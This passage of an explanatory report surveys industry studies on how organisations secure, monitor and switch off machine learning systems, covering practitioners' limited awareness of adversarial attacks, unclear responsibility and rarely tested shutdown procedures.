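Restrictions on a dangerous model also affect people who defend computers from attack. Fable 5's filters block the search for vulnerabilities, which is a large part of a defender's job. The suspension in June deprived Glasswing's members of Mythos 5 as well. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

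Vetting solves part of this problem. A developer that pauses general release can still give a new model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did in April. This suits large software makers and infrastructure companies, which can prove who they are and have staff who know how to use such a model. A small hospital with two IT staff may never apply, yet it runs much of the same vulnerable software. It benefits if the large companies find and fix the flaws and it installs their patches before attackers obtain a comparable model.

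The argument for access is strongest for products that many organisations share, because one defender's work protects them all. It is weaker for a hospital's own badly configured network, which no outside defender will examine and which a criminal with an unrestricted model could search with little effort. A general release would help both the hospital and the criminal, so the developer has to judge which would use the model sooner.

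## What surveys say about how owners decide

Microsoft, Lloyds Bank and Anthropic explained their decisions publicly because outsiders had shown that their systems were vulnerable. Most organisations that run a machine learning model never attract such attention. Interviews and surveys since 2020 suggest that many have never decided whether to accept the risk of a vulnerable model, because nobody there has looked for weaknesses.

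### Few tools and few staff in 2020

The first of these studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), drew on interviews with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity, so the organisations should have been better prepared than most.

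All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems and lacked the right tools to do so. Three said they did secure them, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked tools, but that figure apparently includes the three that said they did secure their systems.) Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

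One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Those priorities would be reasonable for a company that had assessed its own exposure, but few of these organisations could have done so, since only five said they had a working knowledge of such attacks.

Many of the security analysts also assumed that companies like Google and Facebook had already tested their machine learning libraries against attack. Ten organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models. Microsoft sells such services, so its researchers had no obvious commercial reason to report that customers trusted providers too much.

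Owners faced technical obstacles as well as ignorance. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that even basic countermeasures, such as rejecting invalid inputs and installing patches, are hard to apply to modern models, so an organisation that assigned staff to the problem in 2020 would have had few good tools to give them.

### How many practitioners have seen an attack

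Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes.

When these people described the most severe case, most of the descriptions had little to do with fooling a model:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
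|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the five attacks on models were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a clearer case, workers employed by a partner company to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

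Quoting 17% as the share of practitioners who have seen an attack on a model may therefore overstate that share about fivefold. The lower figure of 3.6% could be too low, because 35 respondents were academics without industry experience and respondents can't report attacks they didn't notice. Neither figure can be used as *p* in the cost formula, because *p* is a share of inputs, not practitioners.

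Grosse and colleagues also asked which security measures each organisation used, such as documentation, a fail-safe plan, incident response or security testing. Organisations used more of these measures if their machine learning projects were more advanced, or if the respondent had experienced a circumvention or expected an attack within a year. The organisation's size made no detectable difference.

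Attacks may prompt owners to defend their models, but an organisation that tests and monitors its systems will also notice more attacks, so the defences may explain the reported attacks instead. The count is crude because it gives a written guideline the same weight as a security test.

The researchers checked the survey's answers by also asking about an invented attack, in which training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so some of the concern about real attacks may be equally uninformed.

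### Why practitioners leave models undefended

Many respondents who dismissed evasion attacks said outsiders could not reach the relevant data. That is a good reason if true, but practitioners can misjudge their exposure. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. One worked for a company whose models outsiders could query over the internet, but thought crafted inputs were a danger only if an attacker first got deep into the company's systems. In an SSVC analysis, this person would probably have rated an openly reachable model as well protected.

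Nearly half of the 21 survey respondents had not heard of attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. One had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards.

Responsibility for security was often unclear. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked 83 practitioners who "takes care of the security" of the models where they worked. Most named themselves, colleagues or a designated expert, but some, at both small and large companies, answered "nobody". One relied on Google's and Amazon's cloud services and hoped their default protection was enough. German federal and state ministries partly funded the survey.

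The people Mink and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whose job it was, naming the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers and the owner of the company. Security teams were unlikely to take it on without being asked. One participant in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Seven doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models, including one in health care who could not see what fooling a medical model would achieve. Raff and colleagues would largely agree about hospitals, where attackers can make more money from ransomware than from fooling a model.

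But a participant from a cybersecurity company had seen "plenty of cases" in which common criminals deliberately exploited gaps in the AI or the process around it to commit semi-automated fraud. These criminals had probably never heard of the research on attacking models. The fraud against the Chinese tax office was similarly practical. Practitioners who expect attackers to be mathematicians will therefore underestimate the danger.

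Nine of the 15 believed that something they already had in place worked as a defence. They may have been partly right, because several retrained their models or had people check the results for other reasons, and both can make an attack harder. Bieringer and colleagues did not test whether any of these measures would stop an attack.

Some practitioners understood the danger but had no time or money to address it. One told Mink and colleagues that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals". Another, who worked on military intelligence, said that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and that the total cost could reach millions of dollars a year. Only this participant's team had an explicit requirement to consider such attacks, and it saw them "all the time".

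Loss of accuracy was another obstacle. One participant said a bank would refuse any defence that made its model less accurate, because errors cost it money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the project. Both were making the comparison in Raff and colleagues' formula, but an organisation that does not monitor for attacks has no value for *p*.

### Whether organisations could switch a system off

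A more recent survey by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Among respondents in Europe, 59% did not know.

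In an ISACA poll of more than 3,400 digital trust professionals, only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (*The AI security gap*). Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*). Yet 90% of respondents had colleagues who used AI at work, according to IDM's article on the same poll, *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026).

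ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI auditing, security and risk, so it benefits when organisations look unprepared. An auditor who answers "don't know" may also have a colleague in engineering who could stop the system quickly. The answers are still worrying, because someone who discovers an attack at night needs to know whom to call.

The question about speed also leaves out the fallback. An organisation would have to test its fallback too to know whether it could do without the system.

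The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. A fifth did not know. These answers are consistent with the earlier reports that nobody secures the models, since a board can be answerable for a system even if no employee is assigned to protect it.

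Only 36% of respondents said that people approved most AI-generated actions before the system carried them out. An employer that lets an assistant draft emails but not send them relies on this kind of approval.

Organisations without a shutdown procedure have had few examples to follow. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed instructions for responding to an attack on a model among the things that were missing. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, still listed them as work to be done and ranked them third for cost-effectiveness. The agenda suggests that an organisation using an AI system may need to cut off compromised connections, disable affected applications or coordinate with the provider.

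Even AI developers have been vague about their procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic a score of 50% for its incident procedures because the company had promised to develop them but said little about what they would contain. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that Anthropic could switch off a model quickly, but the government forced the suspension, so it is little evidence of what the company would have done on its own.

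### How often owners withdraw a system

News reports are an obvious place to look for withdrawals. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public collections of AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 of the entries.

The four kinds of response added to an existing list were correcting or restricting the system, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Together they made up between 37% and 42% of all responses, depending on the collection. That share includes lawsuits, compensation and denials as well as restrictions on a system, so it doesn't measure how often owners withdrew a system.

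Many of the incidents also involved no attacker. In one, a court penalised two American lawyers for citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether organisations did what the articles reported. Each entry is based on one article, so if an owner withdrew a system a month after the story appeared, the withdrawal would probably not be counted.

A useful withdrawal rate would be the number of owners who switched off a system because of a weakness, divided by the number who learned of one. News reports give a poor idea of either number. They cover Tay, but not a firm that quietly retires a document sorter or a bank that drops voice recognition without an announcement. They are even less likely to cover an owner who learns of a weakness, tells nobody and keeps using the system.

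Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents about past circumventions, expected attacks and security measures, but not whether their organisation had ever found a weakness and left it in place. The results therefore do not distinguish owners who accepted a risk from owners who never knew about it.

### Who answered the surveys

Each study missed some of the people whose answers would have mattered:

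| Study | Who took part | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Staff of 28 organisations with fairly mature machine learning | Start-ups |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 unpaid volunteers, mostly in Europe | People with no interest in security |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 employees of European start-ups | Large companies |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people, many from online machine learning communities | People who felt they knew too little to answer |
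| Mink and colleagues | 21 people from a freelancing platform, aged 23 to 37 | Older practitioners, and those who do no freelance work |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 auditors, security staff and similar professionals | Most of the engineers who build models |

Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 94 finished it, and the researchers excluded the 11 students among them. The introduction said the survey was about security and privacy. Nearly two thirds of respondents said that securing their models was important or very important, but they knew no more about the subject than the others. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave the answer they thought was expected. Mink and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving security out of their job advertisement, which may be one reason their participants seem so unprepared.

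Large companies can be particularly hard to study. Two multinationals refused to be interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues after assessing the risk. The choice of participants can also hide owners' decisions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. The researchers chose only people who had already used language models, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how many security teams considered these models and decided against them.

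The academic surveys are also old by the field's standards. The attacks that Grosse and colleagues asked about in detail did not include prompt injection. An employer choosing an email assistant in 2026 has official warnings and published attack rates that a data scientist in 2020 did not have.

### Where the surveys and the publicised cases disagree

Participants in the 2022 workshop expected owners to keep more systems running despite known vulnerabilities. The interviews suggest that owners are at least as likely to keep a vulnerable system running without knowing it is vulnerable. Publicised cases cannot show this, because a case becomes public only after somebody has found the weakness.

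In both the surveys and the cases, customers rely heavily on their suppliers. The cloud customers surveyed were about as dependent as the companies that used Cylance or Copilot, though some seem not to have realised it.

The bans on OpenClaw fit the surveys less well. Kakao and the Hong Kong government restricted the agent without reporting any attack on their own systems, whereas Grosse and colleagues found more defences where people had already experienced a circumvention. The difference may arise because a ban takes much less work than hardening a model.

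Owners also seem to worry about different attacks from those in most publicised cases. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked respondents which attack would hurt their organisation most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose evasion, the kind that defeated Cylance's detector. Grosse and colleagues' respondents also rated poisoning highest, but the question about it always came first, and people may have tired by the later ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the fear of poisoning might come from the fame of Tay. One financial technology company told them it was worried about an "attack like Tay" on the model that recommended products to its customers.
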